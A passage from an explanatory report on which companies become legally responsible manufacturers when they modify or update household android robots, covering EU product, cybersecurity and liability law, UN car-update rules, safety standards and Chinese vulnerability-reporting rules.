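| Adds lifting people out of bed, which needs a new protective device in the safety control system | Yes, if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it | Yes, if this changes the robot's intended purpose |
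| Adds a new remote-operation service with weak access controls | Only if it also creates a physical hazard that needs the new protective measures | Probably yes |
| Imports or distributes the robots under its own brand | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows why the purchase contract matters. If the manufacturer sells the android as a platform for other companies' policies, and has assessed the speeds, forces and tasks it will allow, the rental company can stay within that assessment. A separate safety controller that enforces the limits would make it much easier to prove that the company has done so. If the manufacturer assessed only its own policy, the rental company has to determine whether the new one adds risk.

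A company that becomes a manufacturer by modifying robots has to assess the risks, prepare technical documents and declare that the modified robots comply. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it also has to provide support and report exploited flaws. These duties cover only the part it changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole robot. One assessment can cover 1,000 identical robots, but 200 robots with different joints may need their own.

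The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties don't apply to robots placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. This gives operators of older robots a reason to avoid major changes, even useful ones. It is less clear how the Act applies to robots already in customers' homes, because a company that modifies a robot becomes its manufacturer under the Act only if it makes the modified robot available on the market. Renting the robot to another household would probably count as making it available, but it is less certain that sending a new policy to a robot in its current household would.

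A repairer who fits the same part and restores the approved software normally takes on none of these duties, but one who installs unapproved firmware that raises a force limit might. The Machinery Regulation exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat owners as manufacturers if they keep the modified robot for themselves.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable for injuries as a manufacturer, but not for those caused by defects in parts that its change didn't affect. The original manufacturer remains liable for harm caused by updates it controls or by its failure to provide necessary security updates. Countries implement the Directive through their own laws, so the details can vary.

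### Audited updates for cars

Car makers face a stricter system under UN Regulation 156, which requires them to have a software update management system, a documented process for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority or its technical service audits the process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Without the certificate, the maker cannot get approval for a new type of car. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The US doesn't use it, because car makers there certify their own vehicles.

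Before each update, the maker must identify which cars will receive it, confirm that it works with their configurations and check whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or a safe state.

A rule like this would have made the android fleet's manufacturer check which configurations its new force limit suited before changing the motor firmware. It would work less well for the rental company's policy, because Regulation 156 requires audits only of the vehicle maker's process, not of anyone else's who might change a car's software. An audit also doesn't prove that a particular update is good, so a manufacturer with a certified process could still miss a fault like the one in Tesla's version 10.3.

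### Humanoid standards and Chinese rules

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and contains little about software updates. In 2025 a group at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, but the draft covers industrial workplaces rather than homes.

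ETSI EN 303 645, a general standard for connected consumer devices, is more useful for handoffs. It recommends that devices check the authenticity of updates, that manufacturers publish a support period, and that users be able to erase their data easily when a device changes owner. Britain has required a few of its provisions since April 2024, including that manufacturers state how long security updates will last. A fleet buyer elsewhere can get the same protection by writing the standard into its purchase contract.

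In China, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards in February 2026 that includes a part on safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards and doesn't itself impose duties on manufacturers. China's binding rules on security flaws cover network products in general. Since September 2021, they have required a manufacturer to report a flaw to the ministry within two days of learning about it and to fix it promptly. They also forbid researchers to give unpublished details of a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer, so a foreign rental company may have to wait for the manufacturer to warn it.
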